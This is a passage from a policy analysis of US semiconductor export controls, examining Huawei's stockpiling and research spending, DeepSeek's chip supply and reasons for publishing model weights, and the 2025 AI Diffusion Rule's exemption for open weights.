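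The 120-day window in 2020 should have caused a second rush, but Huawei's accounts show almost the same total inventories at the end of 2020 as a year earlier. Huawei may have been selling finished goods while it took in chips, which would have kept the total steady.

Huawei's inventories have stayed high since then. In 2024 its revenue was 20% higher than in 2018, and its inventories were 86% higher. This fits the prediction that firms hold permanently larger inventories under volatile rules, but the evidence is weakened because most of this period came after the rules had settled into a near-total ban. The increase may also partly reflect Huawei's move into new businesses such as car components, or a need for more spare parts because its new Chinese suppliers were less reliable.

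### Did Huawei spend more on research, or just earn less?

Huawei's research spending rose from 15.9% of revenue in 2020 to 22.4% in 2021, almost entirely because revenue fell by 28.6%. Spending in 2021 was only 0.5% higher than the year before and equalled 16.0% of 2020 revenue, so the larger share doesn't show a dramatic response to the ban.

Huawei attributes the fall in revenue mainly to its consumer business, which could no longer get advanced chips for its phones. It had also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in late 2020, so Honor's sales no longer counted towards its revenue.

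In 2025 Huawei's revenue was still 1% below its 2020 level, but its research spending was 36% higher. Research was 21.8% of revenue, and would have been 21.6% with 2020's revenue. The share was high in 2025 because Huawei spent more on research, whereas the nearly identical share in 2021 was due to lower revenue.

From 2018 to 2025, Huawei's research spending rose by 89% and its revenue by 22%. It did not cut its research budget in any of these years, even when it lost more than a quarter of its revenue. Guo Ping, then its rotating chairman, wrote in the 2021 report, "The harder things get, the more we invest in the future." The accounts support his claim, though any company under sanctions would have reason to make it.

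The share of the increase due to unpredictable rules is harder to estimate. Research spending grew fastest in 2019, by 29.7%, when Huawei depended on a series of temporary licences. But revenue also grew quickly that year. If Huawei had kept research at 14.1% of revenue, it would have spent about 121 billion yuan. It spent roughly 11 billion, or 9%, more than that, which revenue growth does not explain. This is larger than the 4.6% increase that Atanassov and colleagues found in American election years, though one company in one year is a very small sample.

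Some of the extra money also went on maintaining what Huawei could already do. Huawei says its 2019 research budget partly funded its "business continuity plan", its effort to keep producing despite the restrictions. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned about 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Huawei counts this work as research in its accounts, but much of it recreated things the company had previously been able to buy.

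### Memory, chip dies and a leaked rule

Huawei's Ascend AI chips need two components that China struggles to make. One is the die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and the other is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei built up large stocks of both, for different reasons.

Huawei's memory purchases are a clear case of buying ahead of a control. According to IFP, a US think tank that campaigns for tighter controls, the US plan to restrict memory sales leaked nearly six months before the rule came out in December 2024. Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. If it kept up normal production during those months, it must have bought memory at about three times its usual rate.

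This was a response to notice of a strict rule more than to volatility, and it supports the Congressional Research Service's warning about early signs of a coming control.

Foreign factories had needed a licence to make advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but Huawei evaded this rule by using shell companies to buy dies secretly from TSMC. IFP put the total at more than two million. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants to keep the controls, says that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, uses two dies, so this would be enough for at most 1.5 million of them.

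Huawei would have wanted these dies even under a stable ban, and it didn't get them by guessing what the next rule would be. This makes the case different from stockpiling, although both left Huawei with a large store of parts.

### Chip output in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 vary by a factor of two. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which McGuire also cites, estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of memory. At two dies per chip, those dies would be enough for 750,000 chips, so the memory shortage was preventing at least 60% of possible output.

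Huawei's one-year supply of memory would have lasted through 2025 if the company had kept production steady, but it was trying to expand quickly, so the supply didn't last that long.

In December 2025, McGuire assumed that Huawei's output in 2026 would reach one million chips in a middle scenario and two million in a high one. He chose generous figures to show that Huawei would fall behind even if production went well, so they are better treated as an optimistic range than as a measurement of what Huawei has made.

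Even so, Huawei remains a small producer of computing power. In McGuire's middle scenario, it makes 9% as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2025 and 15% as many in 2026, but their combined computing power is under 3% of Nvidia's. That figure drops to about 1% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In the high scenario, it falls from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

According to Huawei's published roadmap, its two chips due in 2026 will have less processing power than the 910C, and no Huawei chip will match Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make Huawei's designs in large numbers. US and allied controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and SMIC is limited to a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020.

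In this area, the strictness of policy seems to matter far more than its volatility. The stockpiles helped Huawei for a year or two, but years of rising research spending have not replaced the missing machines. The spending still had some benefit, because Huawei had a domestic AI chip to sell when American ones became unavailable, and some Chinese labs use it.

### More open software

Huawei also published more of its software after the listing. In 2019 it announced plans to release the source code of a database, a compiler and its openEuler operating system. By the end of 2021 it had donated openEuler to a Chinese foundation, and developers had downloaded MindSpore, its free toolkit for building AI models, more than a million times.

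Huawei has a commercial reason to open-source its software. Programmers are used to Nvidia's tools and won't switch to an unfamiliar chip unless its software is good. Free code makes it cheaper for them to try the chip, and lets outsiders find and fix problems that Huawei would otherwise have to find itself. Huawei said the strategy for its computing business included "open hardware, open source software".

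The ban probably strengthened this motive, but Huawei was already a major contributor to open-source projects before 2019, so the ban doesn't fully explain its open-source work. The parallel with AI labs is also not very close, because Huawei makes money on the hardware that its free software runs on, while a lab that publishes its model weights gives away something it could have sold.

### What happened to the suppliers

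Controls on Chinese companies also affect the firms that sell to them. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other firms, before and after the controls.

The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including customers that no control covered. The economists found no evidence that the suppliers made up for this by shifting business to the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' shares did worse than overall market movements would predict, losing about $130 billion in total value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

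The most important point here is that suppliers dropped customers who weren't restricted. A supplier that thinks its customer may be next on the list has little reason to invest in the relationship, so an unpredictable policy can reduce trade more than its rules require. But some suppliers may have dropped these customers because they had already lost their biggest one and a Chinese sales office was no longer worth keeping.

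The $130 billion measures what investors expected the controls to cost suppliers, who may eventually have lost more or less than that.

These results don't conflict with Huawei's rising research budget, because they concern companies that sold to banned customers. A banned customer has to develop replacements for what it used to buy. Its former supplier has no replacements to develop and has lost revenue that could have paid for research. The same export control could therefore raise research spending in China and lower it in the United States.

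The effect of sanctions on Chinese firms' research is hard to measure. Washington picks firms for the Entity List partly because they are technologically strong, and strong firms tend to increase their research anyway. A study comparing listed firms with unlisted ones would therefore find that the listed ones did more research, even if the listing had no effect. Comparing each firm with its own past helps, but Beijing also gives more support to companies that Washington targets, and that support may pay for the extra research. Patent counts are even less reliable, because Chinese governments have often rewarded companies for filing patents regardless of the patents' value.

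### How far this applies to AI labs

Huawei could afford to keep spending on research. At the end of 2021 it had 416 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, enough to fund nearly three years of research at that year's rate, and 175 billion yuan of debt. Half of its operating profit that year came from outside its normal business, mainly from selling parts of the company. The buyers of Honor, its former phone brand, included a firm owned by the Shenzhen city government. Huawei also had no outside shareholders who might have demanded cuts.

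Unlike Huawei, an AI start-up that lost 29% of its revenue would probably have to go back to its investors, who might doubt that it could still compete. Large Chinese internet companies are more like Huawei, since they can pay for AI research with revenue from advertising, games or online shopping.

Much of Huawei's research budget pays engineers, who can keep redesigning products after imports stop, whereas AI researchers need the restricted chips for their experiments. An AI lab could raise its research budget after a ban, as Huawei did, and still run fewer experiments because each one cost more.

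Huawei's extra research also had a clear goal, which was to find substitutes for particular parts. Few AI labs can design a competitive chip, and none can build a leading-edge factory, so they are more likely to look for ways to train models with less compute. That could help them catch up with rivals without making their models any safer.

Huawei's accounts give research spending only as a single total, so they don't show how much it invests in safety. Huawei describes safeguards for its AI models in 2024, including content filters and methods for detecting attacks, but it sells these to banks and other customers as part of its products. Even a full breakdown of spending on these safeguards would reveal little about how a lab decides whether to delay a powerful model for another month of tests.

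## DeepSeek: chips bought before the 2022 controls, and published models

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou, China, that publishes the weights of its models. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which uses computers to trade shares. Like Huawei, DeepSeek started with a supply of American technology that it could no longer freely replace. Its history helps test two common claims: that Chinese firms hoarded chips because they saw the controls coming, and that a shortage of chips makes labs publish their models.

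### What High-Flyer bought

Liang told 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that High-Flyer began with a single GPU and had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. In 2019, High-Flyer set up an AI company and spent about 200 million yuan on Firefly I, a computing cluster with 1,100 GPUs. In 2021, it raised its investment to 1 billion yuan for Firefly II, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Even in 2023, reportedly no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

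The United States restricted A100 sales to China in October 2022. When Yu asked why High-Flyer had stockpiled the chips in 2021, Liang said the company had built up its collection gradually, mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that progress would take a lot of compute. Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few cards.

This explanation is plausible. Liang gave it seven months after the controls began and did not claim to have foreseen them, though doing so would have made him look shrewd. High-Flyer had also increased its GPUs tenfold between 2015 and 2019, so another tenfold increase was consistent with its past growth. But the US government had already put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List by 2021, so a cautious buyer could have worried. A founder who still wanted American chips also had good reason not to boast about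 hoarding them.

Separating trading from research is harder, because what Liang counted as research included studies of how financial markets behave, and a hedge fund can profit from those studies.

Whatever its motive for buying the chips, High-Flyer was using them rather than keeping them as spares for a later shortage. Buying them early was also cheap. Liang put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's cost per year, and said old Nvidia cards sold well second-hand. By the rule for buying early, even a small chance of a ban justifies buying chips that cost so little to hold.

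The chips mattered a great deal once the controls began. Liang said in 2023 that venture capitalists wanted quick returns and were wary of funding research, but that DeepSeek already had computing power and engineers, so it could start without their money.

### Buying after the controls

High-Flyer or DeepSeek may well have bought chips after October 2022 for fear of further controls, but these purchases are much less clear. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for another year. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that estimates of how many H800s and banned H100s DeepSeek obtained vary widely. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of that generation, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a July 2024 interview with Liang.

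Liang gave investors a much lower figure at a meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, confirmed with an investor that it was genuine. But 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that the text came from speech-recognition software, that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it, and that some numbers may be wrong.

In 凤凰网科技's version, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the past month or two. DeepSeek would therefore have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year. An A100 has about a third of an H100's processing power, so High-Flyer's original purchase would equal roughly 3,000 H100s. If these numbers are right, Patel's guess was far too high.

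Liang also told the investors that he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price. Ideally, he would spend their money within six months, because he thought it was better spent on Nvidia chips than left in a bank account. DeepSeek had an immediate use for more chips, although the plan sounds like stockpiling. Liang said that the company chose the size of its models to fit the compute it had, and would have trained larger ones if it could.

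The deliveries came a few months after Washington made the H200 easier to license. That timing would fit a rush to buy when sales reopen, but it isn't clear which chips were delivered. Liang said DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. A lab with an unofficial supply has less reason to react when the official rules change.

By 2026 money had also become a constraint. In 2024 Liang had said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money, and that he had no plans to raise any soon. In 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to Sinocism (2026). He told investors that even this would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. He thought training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting research.

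### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek became known for low costs with its V2 model in May 2024. One of the methods behind those low costs, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. These results take up a chip's fast memory and limit how many users it can serve at once. DeepSeek's method compresses them into shorter lists of numbers and works from those.

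According to ChinaTalk's translation, this cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual method needs. For example, a chip with 40 gigabytes free can hold ten conversations of 4 gigabytes each. If compression cuts each conversation to 0.4 gigabytes, the chip has room for 100, though it may run out of processing power first.

The other method, a sparse mixture of experts, reduces computation by dividing much of the model into many small networks, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time does about a twentieth as much arithmetic as one that uses them all. The whole model still has to fit in memory, usually across many chips.

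DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text) for V2, about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies soon cut their prices.

Liang's statements are evidence about whether the chip controls caused these inventions. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, with a factor of two from model design and training methods and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. In 2026 he said that lower costs let DeepSeek train larger models on the same chips.

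Liang also gave reasons for working on efficiency that were unrelated to the controls. Latent attention began with a young researcher's personal interest, and Liang wanted the models to be affordable. Any lab would benefit from these methods, and Rhodium Group expected developers outside China to adopt them and use the savings to build bigger models. The shortage probably made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but other labs also had reasons to work on it.

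Any effect the controls had here came from their strictness. A lab that knows it will always be short of chips has at least as much reason to economise as one that can't predict its supply.

By Liang's account, the shortage doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek frantic. He told investors that staff rarely worked overtime and could spend about half their time on their own ideas. But he also estimated that DeepSeek was around a year or more behind American labs, and he wanted to cut that gap to six months or even three. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

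### The move to Huawei chips

Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 models they created in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). DeepSeek has since become an important partner for Huawei.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chips do well at inference, which is running a finished model, but struggle with training. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less compute than building one.

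DeepSeek has also published software for Huawei's Ascend chips. In September 2026 it released Ascend support for several of its programming tools, including TileLang, a language that makes it easier to write fast code for different kinds of chip. On 1 December it published the system it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Industry sources told a Chinese newspaper in November that DeepSeek planned to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

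Liang told investors that he estimated it took four of Huawei's new Ascend 950s to replace one current Nvidia chip, and that the Huawei chips arrived two years later. He would write off the Huawei chips over three years at most, compared with five for Nvidia's, because they would soon use too much electricity to be worth running. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent by his estimate to 4,000 Nvidia chips, or 8% of what he thought he needed to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

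Liang said the main purpose of buying Huawei's chips was to help Huawei develop its software and community of users. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading lab to prove its chips work, and DeepSeek gets compute it can't buy elsewhere. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, and perhaps by 2027.

Unpredictable rules are a good reason to have a second supplier, even an inferior one, because rewriting software for a different chip takes time. But a permanent ban on Nvidia chips would be an even better reason, and Shan and Patel also mention pressure to build a wholly Chinese system. DeepSeek's investment in Huawei is therefore weak evidence that it was responding to unpredictable rules.

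### Does publishing save chips?

A shortage of chips and money may be one reason a lab gives away its model, since other people then run it on their own hardware.

Publishing weights lets Chinese labs reach customers through hardware that the labs themselves may not be able to buy. After DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek to their internal systems, according to ChinaTalk. AI Frontiers reports that many users of open Chinese models are Western companies running them on American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he wanted other companies to run its models and worried only that they would run them badly.

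Liang's pricing suggests a different motive, though. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and it sets prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. Over a five-year life, the server would bring in six times its cost. He said outside companies running the same model couldn't match DeepSeek's costs, so they would make no profit at this price.

Suppose serving a customer costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and another company 20. DeepSeek keeps the customer if it charges 6 yuan, but the other company can undercut it if it charges 100. Liang chose a low price and said that publication therefore didn't reduce his revenue, whereas a lab that wanted to pass its customers on to others would charge a high price.

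Serving users was also profitable. ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 analysis by DeepSeek that put R1's daily revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of cost, which implies costs of about $87,000 a day. Liang told investors that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit sales to businesses, although he also said he needed to buy more chips to hit his revenue target.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In May 2023, before DeepSeek had a popular model to serve, Liang already planned to share most of its results publicly. The plan came after the 2022 controls, so he might have expected a shortage, but he said he didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology.

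The shortage may matter more at other labs. Liang said that Zhipu, a Chinese rival also known as Z.ai, seemed forced to publish, but a competitor's opinion of another lab's motives is weak evidence.

### Users abroad, staff and beliefs

Published weights are especially useful to a Chinese lab that wants foreign customers. A bank that won't send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. According to AI Frontiers, many companies and governments prefer open models because they offer more privacy and are easier to adapt. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open models.

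Some countries have few alternatives to published models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with GPUs on offer in 30 of them. Governments and companies elsewhere can still download a small model and run it on ordinary servers.

This is good evidence that publishing models wins users, but not that labs publish them for that reason. DeepSeek puts little effort into consumer products, and Liang says that in 2025 it considered dropping them. He talks more about other companies building on DeepSeek's models than about winning foreign markets.

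There is more direct evidence that DeepSeek publishes to attract and keep staff. In 2024 Liang said that researchers found it rewarding when others followed their work. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that giving back "is an honor, and it attracts talent". In 2026 he told investors that openness gave employees a sense of achievement and held the company together, and that keeping the team stable was the one thing he would not compromise on. He gave much the same reason in a public interview and in a private meeting, which makes it more credible.

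The chip shortage may partly explain why staff are so important to DeepSeek. A researcher who wants to run large experiments can do more at an American lab, so DeepSeek has to attract researchers in other ways. Liang didn't make this argument, but he did say that Chinese researchers lagged mainly because they had less compute to learn with.

Liang's beliefs are another plausible cause of DeepSeek's openness. He told investors that openness was the company's original intention and that its vision required it. He thought AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, and that no company that tried to keep all of that for itself would survive. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he expects to keep even the most advanced models open. This deserves some weight because he was speaking to people who had just invested billions of yuan, some of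 whom might have preferred a monopoly.

His belief in openness doesn't seem to have hurt his business much, however, and he has not yet had to choose between the two. He says publishing would hurt only a company that wanted far higher profit margins. 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, which has the resources for advanced research without the organisational problems of a giant.

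State policy explains DeepSeek's work with Huawei better than it explains DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights. DeepSeek had been publishing models for years before a national AI investment fund contributed 1 billion yuan to its 2026 funding round, less than 2% of the total. In ChinaTalk's view, Liang doesn't want DeepSeek to be an arm of the state but sees value in supporting Beijing's aim of technological independence. When DeepSeek published its Ascend software in December, it said it wanted to help more teams use domestic chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. None of this rules out quieter official encouragement.

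### Labs with more chips

Labs with plenty of American chips generally keep their models closed, while Chinese labs generally publish theirs. Chinese labs make most of the strongest open models, according to AI Frontiers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their main models closed. This pattern would appear if chip shortages were the main reason to publish, but it would also appear if Chinese labs published to win trust abroad. The table also shows several labs that don't fit the pattern.

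| Lab | Access to advanced chips | What it did with its weights | A reason unrelated to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Limited by US controls | Publishes its main models | Staff, and the founder's beliefs |
| Alibaba | Limited, but larger than DeepSeek's | Published many Qwen models; kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 | Sells cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Limited, but larger than DeepSeek's | Kept its main Doubao models closed through 2025 | Has popular apps to put them in |
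| Meta | Ample | Published its Llama models | Earns its money from advertising |
| Mistral (France) | No comparable US ban | Has published some models and kept others closed | Can sell services to firms that run their own models |
| Amazon | Ample | Published Ergo in December 2026 | Sells cloud computing |
| OpenAI | Ample | Moved from open to closed models | Sells access to its models |

The last column is an inference from how each company makes money, not the company's own explanation. It helps explain the labs' decisions that chip supply doesn't. Releasing a free model costs Meta little, because its income comes from advertisements, and can help Amazon or Alibaba if people rent their computers to run it. The same reasoning applies to Huawei's free software. OpenAI, however, would be giving away its main product.

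Companies that don't mainly sell models also have a reason to support other labs' open models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other firms signed an open letter supporting open models. A lack of chips isn't forcing any of the three named firms to publish models, and Nvidia sells more hardware when more people run models themselves.

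DeepSeek, by contrast, sells access to its models. Its low costs help explain how it can afford to publish them, and its staff and founder help explain why it wants to.

Differences among the Chinese companies offer some further support for the shortage explanation. ByteDance and Alibaba have rented many American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, and ChinaTalk says that bigger internet companies, probably including these two, received more Huawei chips than DeepSeek did. Both companies have also kept some of their strongest models closed. But they have far more products in which to use a private model, so chip supply is only one of several differences that could explain this.

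Alibaba's record also shows that calling a whole company open or closed is too crude. In February 2026 it published Qwen3.5 models small enough to run on consumer hardware, which Gomes cites as a sign that powerful computers are no longer essential for using AI. A lab can publish a small model to attract developers and charge for a larger one, and a count of published models would not show this.

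Following one lab over time avoids some of these problems. In 2023 DeepSeek planned to publish its work, and in 2026 it was still publishing its models, although the US government had by then restricted the H800, banned and then allowed the H20 again, and opened the way for H200 sales. If the figures in the leaked meeting transcript are right, DeepSeek's computing power more than doubled in the spring of 2026, yet Liang said at the meeting that its strongest models would probably stay open. Even the larger supply was small by American standards, so it is still unclear what DeepSeek would do with plenty of chips.

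## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its exemption for published weights

DeepSeek had several reasons to publish its models, and a chip shortage was at most one of them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given some developers a legal reason to publish theirs. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, in January 2025. It required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but not to publish the same weights on the internet. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

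### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to all countries, with exceptions that in effect sorted them into three groups, often called tiers.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer accepts certain conditions | No licence, if the recipient takes security measures |
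| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Licences up to a national limit, with more for approved data centres | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Restricted | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

Where a company was headquartered mattered as well as where its data centre was. An Indian company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified for the exceptions that German companies had.

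The rule set a basic limit for each middle country, through the end of 2027, of 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS could double the limit for a government that promised to protect the chips. A single buyer could also import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

Data centres that passed a security review had a separate, larger allowance. A company from a middle-tier country could have about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such companies' clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models.

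Companies from favoured countries could get one approval for data centres in both the favoured and middle groups. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 of them in India. It would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

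### The control on closed models

The rule was the first US export control on model weights. It applied to closed models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. BIS explained how to estimate the number for a simple model:

operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens for a language model. Training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The model behind DeepSeek's R1 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

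The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by US export rules, which in practice meant almost any model of that size.

The rule exempted published weights regardless of how much computing went into them. It also exempted closed models made by modifying a published one, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that whether a model counted as published depended on the terms of its licence. A model that anyone could download might not have qualified if its developer restricted how people passed it on.

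BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best published one, since a hostile government could download the published one. Each stronger published model would therefore have exempted more closed models. If a lab had published a model that would normally take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have needed a licence.

### Who had a reason to publish

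Suppose a company in the UAE trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model is better than any published one. A bank in Egypt wants to run it on its own computers. The company would need an American licence to send the weights, and BIS would probably refuse. If the company published the weights instead, the bank could download them immediately without a licence.

The company could also keep the weights at home and let the bank use the model over the internet, which the rule did not restrict. Publishing therefore had a legal advantage only if the weights themselves had to leave the country, for example because a customer would not send its data abroad.

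A French or American developer would also have needed a licence to send the weights to the Egyptian bank. The main difference was that, if it met the security conditions, it could have installed the model in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, whereas the UAE company would have needed one. The UAE company would also have needed a licence for a data centre in Germany, though BIS would normally have granted it. So the incentive to publish was strongest for developers outside the favoured countries, but developers inside them had it too.

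The exemption would have given hardly any developer an immediate reason to publish its weights. BIS knew of no open model that had reached the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the few labs close to it in early 2025 were probably all American. These labs mostly sold access over the internet, so they had little to gain from publishing. Labs with models below the threshold could export them freely even if they were closed. The rule formally covered Chinese labs, but DeepSeek was far below the threshold and already published its models.

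The rule might have mattered more within a year or two. A middle-tier country that gave its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s to one lab could have produced a controlled model, since that many chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. CSIS argued that the rule gave such countries a reason to favour open models. This was a reasonable forecast, but the rule did not last long enough to test it.

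### Four months of notice

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, and published limits for three years ahead so they could plan. The economic models predict that when a strict rule has a known starting date, companies will rush to buy chips before it and pause building data centres that might not get enough of them.

BIS tried to discourage a rush to buy chips early by counting those exported from 13 January onward against each country's limit. A country would have gained little by importing early, but each company in it would still have wanted to buy before others there used up the limit. Nvidia was already struggling to meet demand for its newest chips that winter, so early orders would not necessarily have brought early deliveries.

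The companies' public statements were mostly attempts to change the rule. Nvidia called it misguided. Oracle, which had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, said the rule would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in January that his company could meet the security standards. By late February he was urging the new administration to drop the limits on middle-tier countries and warning that customers there would turn to China if they could not rely on American supply.

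Two AI labs were more favourable. OpenAI proposed in March to keep the three groups but move more countries into the favoured one. Anthropic supported the rule in April and asked for a lower limit on purchases without a licence and easier access for countries in the middle group with secure data centres. All these companies had money at stake, since chip and cloud companies would have lost sales and American labs stood to gain from limits on foreign competitors.

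The rule is a poor explanation for Microsoft's decision to halt or delay several data-centre projects in spring 2025. The sites were in Indonesia, Britain, Australia and three American states, and only Indonesia was outside the group of countries the rule favoured. A general change in Microsoft's plans is a better explanation.

Companies also had good reason to doubt that the rule would survive. A new president took office a week after its release, and the industry was lobbying hard against it. A company might sensibly have lobbied against the rule instead of changing its orders. The long notice period made the rule predictable only if people believed the rule would still be there when the period ended.

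On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it, but gave no date or details for the replacement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In the 18 months before BIS formally removed most of the rule, a developer planning a large closed model knew that the licence requirement was suspended, but not what might follow it.

Large Gulf projects followed within days. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its latest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The US government also reportedly reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, whereas the basic limit would have allowed about 50,000 H100s over three years. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia soon joined a plan for a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi.

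These deals are the best evidence that the rule, or uncertainty about it, had been holding projects back, but that evidence is weak. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and both sides wanted deals to announce. Projects of this size also take months to negotiate, so the companies must have been preparing them while the rule was still due to apply.

The rule allowed data centres more chips if they improved their protection against theft, and it let companies send some closed weights only to places with such protection. When BIS dropped the rule, companies lost that reason to spend money on security.

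### Why exempt the files that nobody can recall?

BIS gave practical reasons for exempting published weights. It said that open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that small companies and independent researchers could use them in ways the original developers had not thought of. For example, small teams had used open models to build many leading translation applications. Outsiders could also study the risks and develop defences. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

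Licensing would also be hard to combine with publication, because a developer can't apply for a licence for every person who might download a file. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Another article there warns that limits on American open models would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese ones.

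These arguments explain why a licence suits closed weights better than published ones, but they don't show that publication is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers cannot recall published models and that users can get round their safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from developers' loss of control after publication, and argues that export controls have to work at other points.

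The exemption seems inconsistent with BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights. BIS wanted a presumption of denial because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and because copies would be difficult to stop. Publishing weights gives everyone that access, yet a developer could do it without a licence, even though it might have needed one to send the weights to a single well-guarded foreign data centre.

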